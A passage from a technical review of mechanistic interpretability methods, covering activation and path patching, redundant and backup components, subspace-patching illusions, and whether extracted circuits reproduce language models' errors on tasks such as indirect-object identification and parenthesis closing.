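A score of "Warsaw" minus "London" in the original run would not distinguish the first kind from the third, just as it would not distinguish L10H7 from a true recalling head in GPT-2 small. The fourth kind might favor either answer. Repeating the test with single-sentence and coherent conflicts would show whether a head that reverses has shifted between two operations, as the reply requires, or whether removing it disrupts a different part of the network each time.

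The reply also needs evidence that copying and recall are separable. If they are, removing the copied word's contribution should leave the logit of "Warsaw" about where it would be with no false statement in the prompt. Most of the interventions above cannot show this, because the researchers recorded which answer the model gave, and a true answer becomes more frequent whether recall gets stronger or copying gets weaker. Jin and colleagues come closest with their attention-blocking experiments, which show that the two answers depend on different words, but they too measured one answer's probability at a time.

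Finally, the strengths of the two computations, measured separately, should predict which answer the model gives on prompts not used to measure them. If the two compete in Qwen3-14B, switching from the plain question to "Of course, the capital of" should strengthen recall, weaken copying, or both, by enough to raise the rate of true answers from 0% to 95%. But a model could give the same answers without any competition if it treated the second wording as a different request and never retrieved the true capital under the first.

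## Redundant, superposed and dormant causes

Most studies patch one component at a time, which shows only how the output responds to that replacement. Patching this way can miss a cause that has a duplicate, treat several causes inside the same component as one, or change the answer through a route the model does not ordinarily use. The pathway tests described so far do not account for these problems.

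### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C affects the output. C may need both inputs (an AND gate) or at least one (an OR gate). In the table, 1 is a component's clean value and 0 is its corrupted value, and the clean behaviour appears only when C is 1.

| Experiment | A, B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
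|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0, 1 | 0 (breaks) | 1 (no change) |
| Noise A and B | 0, 0 | 0 (breaks) | 0 (breaks) |
| Corrupted run | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1, 0 | 0 (no change) | 1 (restored) |
| Denoise A and B | 1, 1 | 1 (restored) | 1 (restored) |

B behaves like A throughout, and patching C itself works in both directions. Noising therefore finds all three components of the AND gate but only C in the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. (Heimersheim and Nanda's paragraph on the OR gate twice has "denoising" where the logic requires "noising".)

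Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one throw at a time reveals no cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies a formal definition of causation to a forest fire with two possible sources. If either source is enough to start the fire, only the pair qualifies as a cause, but if the fire needs both, each qualifies separately.

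Patching in both directions only doubles the number of runs, but this remedy fails when AND and OR gates combine. Suppose the clean behaviour appears if A and B are both clean, or if D and E are both clean. Noising A has no effect because D and E still suffice, and denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted. The same goes for B, D and E, so single patches in both directions miss both pathways.

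Patching components in pairs would find these causes. Denoising A and B together restores the behaviour, as does denoising D and E together, but denoising A and D together does nothing. Joint patches can show which components belong together, unlike a list of single effects.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) notes that the number of ways causes can overlap or depend on each other grows superexponentially with the number of variables. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds the most useful component to a set at each step. In the four-component example, this search would stall at the first step because no component is useful alone.

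### Two strong causes with weak effects

Two causes can be redundant without forming an exact OR gate. Mueller points out that two neurons may feed a third whose response levels off, so the second signal adds little to the first. Suppose heads P and Q both copy the wrong answer to a later MLP block. The block adds 3.0 to the wrong answer's score when it receives both copies, 2.8 when it receives one, and nothing when it receives neither. A third head, R, directly adds 0.8 to the right answer's score. On the clean prompt, the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores is 0.8 − 3.0 = −2.2, so the model answers incorrectly. In the corrupted run, all three heads contribute nothing and the difference is 0.

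| Patched | Score after noising | Effect | Score after denoising | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | −2.0 | +0.2 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Q alone | −2.0 | +0.2 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| P and Q together | +0.8 | +3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| R alone | −3.0 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Noising makes R look four times as important as P or Q, although P and Q produce the error. This distortion affects the central claim of a two-pathway explanation, which compares the strengths of two groups. Adding up the single effects from noising gives 0.4 for the wrong answer and 0.8 for the right one, so the losing side would look stronger. Denoising gives 5.6 and 0.8, which nearly doubles the true strength of the winning side.

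Comparing the two directions could also help interpret the image study by Liu and colleagues, whose low ratios of joint to individual effects have several possible causes. They measured these ratios only by restoring clean activations. In the example above, the ratio for P and Q is 3.0 / 5.6 = 0.54 under denoising but 3.0 / 0.4 = 7.5 under noising. Two independent components that cancel would give a ratio below 1 in both directions. Patching noised activations into the clean run, first for each group separately and then for all groups together, would therefore show whether the groups are redundant.

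It is unclear how often large models contain causes like P and Q. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each can be measured. Chen and colleagues have since found two accurate and almost separate circuits for the indirect-object task. This comes closer to a demonstration, but a circuit that is sufficient when the rest of the network is inactive may work differently when the rest is active.

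Mueller still thinks researchers should not treat missing redundant causes as a minor loss. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single patches will systematically miss the more redundant kinds. Continuous scores are of limited help because researchers usually apply a cut-off, which turns graded effects back into a list of causes and non-causes.

Checking whether a finished circuit reproduces the model's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. Either node alone matches the model on every input when the other is set to zero, and so do both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, each of which omits half of the mechanism.

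Intervening on A distinguishes the full model from a circuit containing only B. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit still outputs 0. More generally, Mueller recommends both removing a component's activation when it is present and inserting it when it is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that finding interventions that separate redundant pathways is an unsolved problem in large networks, where these pathways may depend on context.

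### Backup components

A duplicate component may also stay idle until the active one fails. Mueller calls this preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later. Removing the active component has little effect because the idle one takes over, and removing the idle one has no effect unless the researcher has already removed the active one.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts about facts. They measured how much each layer added directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the same logit fell.

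For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller than the first, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer may also disrupt the layers that read from it. In the examples examined closely, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for the model to develop backups.

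Heimersheim and Nanda put the share of the lost contribution that later components made up for in that study at about 70%. If a head adds 3.0 to the score, later components would supply about 2.1 after its removal, and the measured effect would be only 0.9. They consider such a remainder large enough to notice, and in an exploratory search it is. But a study that kept only effects above 1.0 would drop this head and keep one that adds only 1.2 but has no backup.

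Backups can also cause a researcher to misclassify a component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes and tested the models on the full range of their training text. Later components usually replaced only part of the lost contribution, but the amount varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the original. If a head that supports the right answer contributed 3.0 to the score, and later components added 3.6 when it was removed, the score would rise by 0.6. A researcher sorting components by the sign of this change would then group the head with those that cause errors.

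Some of this repair happens without any backup component. Rushing and Nanda trace part of it to the last LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model scores its vocabulary. When the stream shrinks, the model divides it by a smaller number, so the remaining contributions count for more. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that erase less when the head is removed.

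McGrath and colleagues saw a similar pattern in whole MLP blocks. Late blocks lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer, and lowered it less after the researchers removed an attention layer that favoured that answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* reports opposition between late attention layers and late MLP blocks as a source of errors. But the model could complete the prompts in McGrath and colleagues' study correctly, so this opposition can also occur as routine counterbalancing. A study of errors has to show that the opposition is different or stronger when the model is wrong.

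Path patching prevents later components from reacting. The researcher lets a replaced activation affect the output directly but keeps every other component at its original value, so the measured effect of the head in the example would be its full 3.0. This measurement leaves out the head's effects through other components, and mapping those routes takes a separate run for each connection. An idle backup doesn't belong in an explanation of the original error because it didn't contribute to that error. Researchers need to know about it mainly to predict what will happen when they suppress something else.

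### Causes that reach the output only through others

Single patches can also miss the early steps of a pathway. Mueller shows that A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. In his example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

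The equivalent in a network might be a component A that raises the score by 2.0 through B and lowers it by 2.0 through D. Its total effect is zero, though path patching through B alone would give 2.0. Path patching can also show whether B passes on A's signal or merely amplifies a signal that A sends directly, which ordinary patching can't do, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

Mueller illustrates the omission with a circuit that continues numbered lists in the very small language model Pythia 70M. The circuit's units were sparse features, directions in the activations that a separate network learns so that only a few are active at once. One feature in layer 3 detected succession, the step from one item to the next, but the original circuit included no inputs to it. Earlier researchers had scored every feature by its effect on the final answer, so they missed its inputs.

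Mueller found a chain of features when scoring them by their effect on the layer 3 feature instead. Layer 0 features detected particular numbers, layer 1 features detected sequences of numbers, and layer 2 features detected increasing sequences. The search also returned features that respond to citations, probably because of the texts in the sample. Scoring by local effects recovers missing steps, but it also makes the graph larger, with more features that are irrelevant to the behaviour.

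### Several features in one component

According to Mueller, the numbered-list circuit combines one mechanism that promotes the next item in a sequence with another that copies earlier elements of the list. After a list of three items, both promote "4". A two-answer score would therefore put their components in one group, and a researcher would count one pathway instead of two.

Features can share a component as well as a side. In superposition, in the usual sense, the features' directions overlap. For example, three features can fit in two dimensions with directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, at strength 2, a reading along its own direction gives 2, and a reading along each of the others gives 2 × cos 120° = −1. Removing the first feature therefore also changes the readings of the other two.

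Patching a whole component measures the sum of its contributions, which can hide separate causes. Suppose a head contributes −3.0 by copying the wrong name and +2.5 by suppressing a repeated word. Its net effect is −0.5, so it appears to be a weak member of the wrong-answer group. If the second contribution were +3.0, the net effect would be zero and the head would drop out of the results.

A narrow minimal pair partly protects against this. If the two prompts differ only in the name to copy, the suppression of the repeated word is roughly the same in both runs, so the patch measures only the copying. Noise doesn't protect against it because it disturbs many features at once. The image study used the least selective corruption, noise on the image, and restored some of the largest units, whole attention layers and MLP blocks.

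Patching smaller units is the obvious remedy. Li and Subramani's circuits were far more specific to their tasks when the units were neurons than when they were whole components. But neurons can also carry several features. Sparse features aim to separate them, but this requires training an extra network, which takes considerable computing power and may not transfer if somebody later fine-tunes or prunes the model. Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents. Another option is to search directly for a direction that carries particular information, but the search can find one even where the model does not use it.

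### A direction that the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens. To patch along a direction, the researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along it and keeps the rest. If h is the activation in the run being patched, h′ the activation from the other run, and v a direction of length 1, then

patched activation = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

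Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes the output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore x, and the third value carries the signal. The first also varies with x, but it is disconnected because its weight in the output is 0. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so the researchers call it dormant.

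The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in a run with x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) in a run with x = 5. Patching only the first value from the second run into the first gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching only the second value changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. We can also patch along the diagonal between these two values, v = (1, 1, 0) / √2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so this patch adds (2, 2, 0), giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

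The patch has the same effect as replacing the value that carries the signal, but leaves that value unchanged. It uses variation in the disconnected value to activate the dormant one. No input could produce the resulting state (3, 2, 1), because the second value is 0 on every input. Patching the whole plane of the first two values, instead of a line within it, gives (5, 0, 1) and does not change the output.

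Makelov and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Wang and others had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but plays no significant part in the task. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

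The researchers patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. To find directions, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the intended effect on the answer. They tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

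| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

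Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of that effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch activates "a dormant parallel pathway". They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so that direction cannot reflect anything the block had learned.

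The direction in the residual stream is their success case. It kept most of its effect without the ignored part, and its cosine similarity with a direction they had calculated separately from what the name-copying heads attend to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Searching the residual stream is safer because every earlier update at that position passes through it, so no information can bypass the patch there. The trained direction also had more effect than patching the whole stream, which may mean that other information in the stream opposed the change. But the training favoured directions with large effects, which could account for some of the excess.

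In the second setting, Makelov and colleagues patched between facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They again found directions in MLP blocks where patching changed the answer, while patching the whole block, or the direction without its disconnected part, had little effect. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, a method that edits facts by slightly changing a block's weights has nearly the same effect as a patch-like intervention along one direction. This may explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

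They expect the phenomenon to be common. Any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream probably has one direction that varies with the message and another that could write the message. A search can combine these directions even if the block plays no part in the task.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about the geometry of a network's representations and argue that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations.

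Their example is the third hidden value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They calculate that after removing the disconnected part of its direction, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so it would count as an illusion under the test. But the vector that remains in their calculation is shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it defines, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1, and this gives exactly 5.

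Rescaling removes the objection that Wu and colleagues expected it to strengthen. But this small network cannot show whether the test works, because the diagonal direction also gives 5 when treated the same way. The output depends on the hidden values only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and removing the disconnected part from either vector leaves that direction. The test can distinguish directions in GPT-2 small because its MLP blocks write to hundreds of dimensions.

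They also dispute the experiments. The direction in the MLP block flipped at most 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that the percentage of logit difference removed can be large even if the model's output barely changes. For example, a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about 50% of it.

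The objection is correct about the measure but weaker here, because the average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Removing almost half of that difference is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues note that a few such components together could flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues' results illustrate the drawback of counting only flipped answers. They trained directions on single heads in layer 8, including the two that earlier work had identified as carrying the position signal, and every head scored 0%. Those two heads together scored less than 20%, and the score approached the whole layer's only as the researchers added the other heads. Wu and colleagues infer that the heads carry the signal jointly. But a head that supplied a third of the change needed to flip the answer would also score 0% alone, so the result doesn't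 show whether the heads must work together or their effects simply add up.

Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and did not test it on other pairs, so each direction may only insert one particular answer. But this criticism doesn't make a successful patch better evidence of where the model stores the fact.

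The two groups agree on much of the evidence for locating a cause. Wu and colleagues also found that directions in the residual stream after layer 8 flip about 70% of answers while those in the MLP block flip 4%, and they conclude that the block carries hardly any information about name order. The groups still disagree, in part, about which units count as real. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their small network could be described in rotated coordinates, in which the diagonal direction carries the signal and the disconnected and dormant directions lie elsewhere. They also acknowledge that the MLP block might contain two meaningful subspaces whose contributions cancel, but consider this unlikely because the directions exist even with random weights and because strong features that cancel almost exactly are probably rare.

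### From directions to pathways

For two-pathway explanations, the diagonal patch is the clearest example of a method that creates the pathway it reports. A researcher who trained one direction to promote the right answer and another to promote the wrong one could probably find both in an MLP block that has no role in the error. Checking for this takes only two more patches, one of the whole block and one of the direction without its disconnected part. Searching only the residual stream is safer, but a direction found there shows what the model represents at that point, not which component put it there.

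This problem does not explain the results of the error studies discussed so far, because they replaced, removed or rescaled whole heads, blocks and layers, and a block's complete output from another run is at least a state that the block can reach. But similar arithmetic can apply between components. Suppose two heads respond to the same word, and one always adds 2.0 to the right answer's lead while the other always subtracts 2.0. Patching either head alone changes the lead by 2.0, so the two look like opposed components of equal strength. Patching both changes nothing, because their effects cancel. The heads do oppose each other, but their opposition cannot explain why the model makes an error, and only the joint patch reveals this.

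## Whether the explanation reproduces the model's actual errors

A set of components can pass every test so far, including joint patches, without explaining the model's mistakes. To check whether a circuit explains an error, we can run it on an input the model gets wrong, with the rest of the network ablated. If it does explain the error, it should give the same wrong answer. Error agreement is the share of the model's mistakes on which this happens. For example, if the model answers "Courtney" when the correct answer is "Sara", a circuit that answers "Sara" or "Tom" does not reproduce the error.

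Average faithfulness measures something else. A common version is

F = (m circuit − m empty) / (m model − m empty)

where m is the right answer's average lead over its strongest rival and "empty" means that everything is ablated. Suppose a model gets 99 prompts right by a lead of 4.0 each and one wrong by 1.0, so that its average lead is 3.95. A circuit that gave the right answer a lead of 3.95 on all 100 prompts would have a faithfulness of exactly 1 and an error agreement of 0.

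Counting matching answers instead of averaging the correct answer's lead is still a weak test of whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors if those errors are rare. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* scores circuits by how often they match the model's own answers, including its mistakes, and the published indirect-object circuit for GPT-2 small matches 99.00% of them. But when only the two names in the prompt count as answers, the model is wrong less than 1% of the time, so a circuit that was always right would score about as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise warn that aggregate faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs.

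### What circuits do with the model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured each circuit's agreement with the model separately on prompts the model answered correctly and prompts it got wrong. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small made 884 mistakes in 100,000 test prompts. The evaluation used all of these mistakes and a sample of 10,000 correct answers. It covered the published circuit of 26 heads and circuits from three automated methods: ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, which trains a gate on each connection to learn which to keep.

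The table shows results under mean ablation. For the last column, the researchers paired errors with correct answers on which the model's top two candidates were about as close as they were on the errors.

| Task and circuit | Faithfulness | Error agreement | Correct agreement | Correct agreement, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, published circuit | 0.956 | 15.2% | 99.5% | 94.9% |
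| Indirect object, ACDC | 1.167 | 11.8% | 97.3% | 91.1% |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 41.7% | 99.1% | 81.9% |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 11.4% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| Docstring, published circuit | 1.017 | 35.8% | 77.1% | 72.9% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 69.4% | 65.6% | 56.7% |

On the indirect-object task, the circuits preserved nearly all of the model's correct choices but lost most of its errors. The automated methods did not explicitly favour right answers, since they minimised the KL divergence from the model's full output. However, only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the circuits were errors.

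Circuits do not always show a gap between how often they reproduce the model's correct answers and how often they reproduce its errors. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model reads a Python function and chooses the next argument to describe from 14 candidates. The model is wrong on 35% of prompts, and the EAP-IG circuit reproduced its errors slightly better than its correct answers. The gap can also narrow because a circuit reproduces correct answers less often. When the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts instead of averages, the gap for the published docstring circuit shrank from 41 to 8 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2%. The same change raised agreement on errors in the indirect-object task to between 17.6% and 51.4%.

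Six further settings came from a public benchmark. In these settings, three models answered multiple-choice science questions, and one of them also subtracted numbers. Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the harder science questions used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of its correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Part of the gap between how often circuits match correct choices and how often they match errors can come from close calls, which any disturbance may flip. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's connections matched 80.0% of all correct choices and 54.9% of errors. But it matched only 46.7% of the correct choices with margins as small as the errors', so the gap disappeared. Comparing choices with similar margins also shrank the gap in several other science settings, but the gap remained in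 every indirect-object circuit.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving errors more weight during the circuit search. On the indirect-object task, giving errors half the total weight raised ACDC's average error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered its correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the main test set's error rate, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave slightly higher agreement, 44.2% on errors and 91.4% on correct prompts.

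### What a low score implies

The missing errors need not come from a separate mechanism that the circuit lacks, as a simple calculation suggests. Suppose the model's lead for the right name is normally distributed with a mean of 3.5 and falls below zero on 0.9% of prompts, much as in GPT-2 small. Suppose also that a circuit captures the mean and 70% of the variance, and that the rest of the variance comes from many small, unrelated influences that the circuit omits.

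This circuit would reproduce 99.9% of the model's correct choices and about 17% of its errors. The errors are mostly on prompts where the omitted influences happened to combine against the right name, so averaging them out makes the circuit choose the right name. Even a circuit that captured 90% of the variance would reproduce only about 53% of the errors. The effect would remain if we compared correct choices and errors with margins of the same size. With 70% of the variance captured, the circuit would agree with the model on 98% of prompts where the right name leads by 0.5 and on 15% of those where it trails by 0.5.

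The published circuit's matched figures, 94.9% and 14.8%, look much like this. But a low score is as consistent with a hidden competing influence as with omitted influences that are small and unrelated. To tell which, a researcher has to examine what the circuit left out.

A study that scores only two candidate names counts only one kind of error, choosing the wrong name, so it doesn't have to explain the model's other failures. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let GPT-2 small continue 300 indirect-object prompts freely and counted anything but the right name as a failure. The model failed on 20.3% of the prompts, compared with the 0.9% that Zhang and colleagues found. The prompts differ, but much of the difference presumably comes from continuations that are not names at all.

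### Adding components until the errors return

To find which omitted heads mattered, Zhang and colleagues then searched 3,574 possible additions to the published circuit, each a head at a particular position in the sentence. At each step they used gradients to pick promising candidates and tested these exactly. They rewarded error agreement and penalised extra size and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a point.

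The search selected 63 additions to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, agreement with the model's errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement with its correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. On another 5,200 new prompts, agreement with correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the researchers had intended to allow.

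A constant added to the repeated name's logit, sized to lower correct agreement as much as the additions did, raised error agreement only to 20.4%, so the additions did more than bias the circuit toward the wrong name. Random additions with the same structure gave error agreement between 17.3 and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. The chosen heads did far better than random ones, but random ones typically doubled error agreement, which we would expect if many heads carry some of the missing influence. The gain also held under a different ablation that used activations from other prompts as replacements. Error agreement then rose from 40.9 to 60.9%, and correct agreement rose too.

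### How the same heads pick the wrong name

An attention head forms a query at the position it writes to and compares it with a key at each earlier position. It then reads values mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query. In the indirect-object circuit, name-mover heads read a name and raise its logit. Subject-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, make the name movers avoid the repeated name by altering their queries.

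Take one of the study's prompts, "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". Suppose that a name mover's match score is 3.0 for "Sara" and 1.0 for "Courtney". Softmax turns these into attention of 88 and 12%, and the head copies "Sara". The head can end up copying "Courtney" in two ways. If the query changes so that "Courtney" scores 3.2, or if the key changes so that "Sara" scores 0.8, attention to "Courtney" rises to 55%. (The scores are invented.)

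Zhang and colleagues traced both kinds of change in the 137 recovered errors. In the first kind, added heads bring in information from the object word, here "bone", which changes how the subject-inhibition heads read the repeated name. The name movers' queries then favour the subject. When the researchers patched only this altered inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

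To test the object's role, they replaced the information that the added heads retrieved from the object with the corresponding information from a prompt about a "snack". This restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated the test with the subject-inhibition outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so most of the object's influence passes through the subject-inhibition heads. The experiment doesn't show which property of a bone matters. The original circuit could not have reflected that property, presumably because mean ablation replaced the relevant outputs with averages over prompts about many objects.

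The second change starts in the first layer, where five added heads write at the position of the correct name. Later MLP blocks transform what these heads write, which alters the keys that name movers use to find "Sara". Ordinary name movers then attend to it less, while negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, attend to it more. Patching only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and patching the keys at other positions reproduced none.

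Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, either change alone was enough on at least 18 prompts. Those errors are overdetermined, like the outputs of the OR gates above.

### Rivals, altered inputs or many small influences

In the traced errors, the heads that write the wrong name are the same ones that write the right name on other prompts, but they receive different information. The object word supplies no candidate answer and seems to interfere with a mechanism that otherwise works. A two-pathway explanation would instead need one group of heads that retrieves "Sara" and another that retrieves "Courtney". Someone who measured only contributions to "Sara" minus "Courtney" would see the name movers pushing toward the wrong answer and could easily label them a wrong-name pathway.

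Many influences are involved, because the 63 additions outnumber the 26 heads of the original circuit. But most of the recovered errors depend on a signal that passes through four subject-inhibition heads, so one mechanism with altered inputs from many places describes the errors best. This applies only to the 137 errors the researchers traced. Of the 225 errors, the extended circuit missed 56 and the original circuit already reproduced 32, so some errors come from the published mechanism alone.

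Earlier work had shown that misleading the mechanism produces errors. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and others, who first described the circuit, reasoned that a mechanism which detects repeated names should fail if the right name is repeated too. They inserted a sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives away the milk. The model then scored John above Mary on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% without the inserted sentence and 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. They do not fully understand these cases, in which the subject-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary".

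Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also found an effect of object words in their audit. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. They searched for a sparse feature responsible for the failures and found one labelled "cryptographic keys", which was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Removing it reduced the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts from three to two. With different random seeds for the prompts, the failures on "the keys" persisted, but the feature ranked first in only one run of five. The object evidently affects whether the model fails, but the feature most strongly correlated with failure did not cause that effect.

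### Sound and faulty parentheses

Other studies trace errors to more parts of the model. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on closing one to four parentheses in a line of code such as "print(str(str(412", where each possible number of closing parentheses is a single token. All the models were perfect when one or two were needed, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% when four were needed.

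The researchers used logit attribution to check which of the four tokens each component favoured. They called a component's mechanism sound if it picked the right token at least 70% of the time in more than one version of the task. Few components met this standard. In CodeLlama-7b, 34 of 1,024 heads reached 70% on at least one version, seven on more than one, and one on all four versions. That last head was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%.

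Rai and colleagues conclude that errors occur when faulty mechanisms "overshadow" sound ones. This has the form of a two-pathway explanation, but the study separates faulty from sound mechanisms by a cut-off on a scale of reliability, so a head that is right 69% of the time and one that is right 5% of the time both count as faulty. Nothing in the study indicates that the faulty components share a computation, and the researchers describe many components that make their own predictions. Some components also promote the correct token and a wrong one at the same time. One neuron in CodeLlama has weights that promote both the three-parenthesis and four-parenthesis tokens, so whenever it supports the correct one it also supports the closest alternative.

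The paper describes the unreliable components as introducing noise. But random noise would sometimes favour the right answer, so a score of 0% means that the unreliable components bias the model against the right answer every time. This may be because the prompts vary only in a three-digit number. The 150 test prompts for each version are nearly identical, so if the model fails on one, it is likely to fail on all.

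The repair, called RASTEER, multiplies the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads took GPT-2 XL from 0 to about 100% on three and four parentheses, and strengthening 60 did the same for every model except GPT-2 small on four parentheses. So the information needed for the right answer was available in most of these models, as a two-pathway explanation would predict. On HumanEval, a general coding test, strengthening 20 heads changed two models' scores by less than a point and raised Llama2-7b's from 11.6 to 17.1%.

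But in Pythia-6.9b, either of two non-overlapping sets of four reliable heads was enough to bring accuracy to about 100%, so the reliable heads were not a single unit. Patching had also identified heads that matter earlier in the computation, at other positions. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening five of these along with the reliable heads cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may exaggerate the gains and that adding up separate contributions may overlook components that work by suppressing noise.

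### Arithmetic without a rival

In arithmetic, there may be no group of components that opposes the right answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of the network do most of the computation. One raises the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180 when the result lies in that range, and others respond to facts such as whether an operand is even. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable rule. Each neuron slightly raises the logit of the right answer, and together they usually make it the highest.

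They considered two reasons for failure and compared 50 prompts the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. On this evidence, errors come from weak support and not from a competitor.

However, Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit using only prompts the model answered correctly. In the failure test, they measured support for the right answer but not for the one the model gave, so neither step could have revealed a rival pathway. The difference they found is small and rests on 100 prompts.

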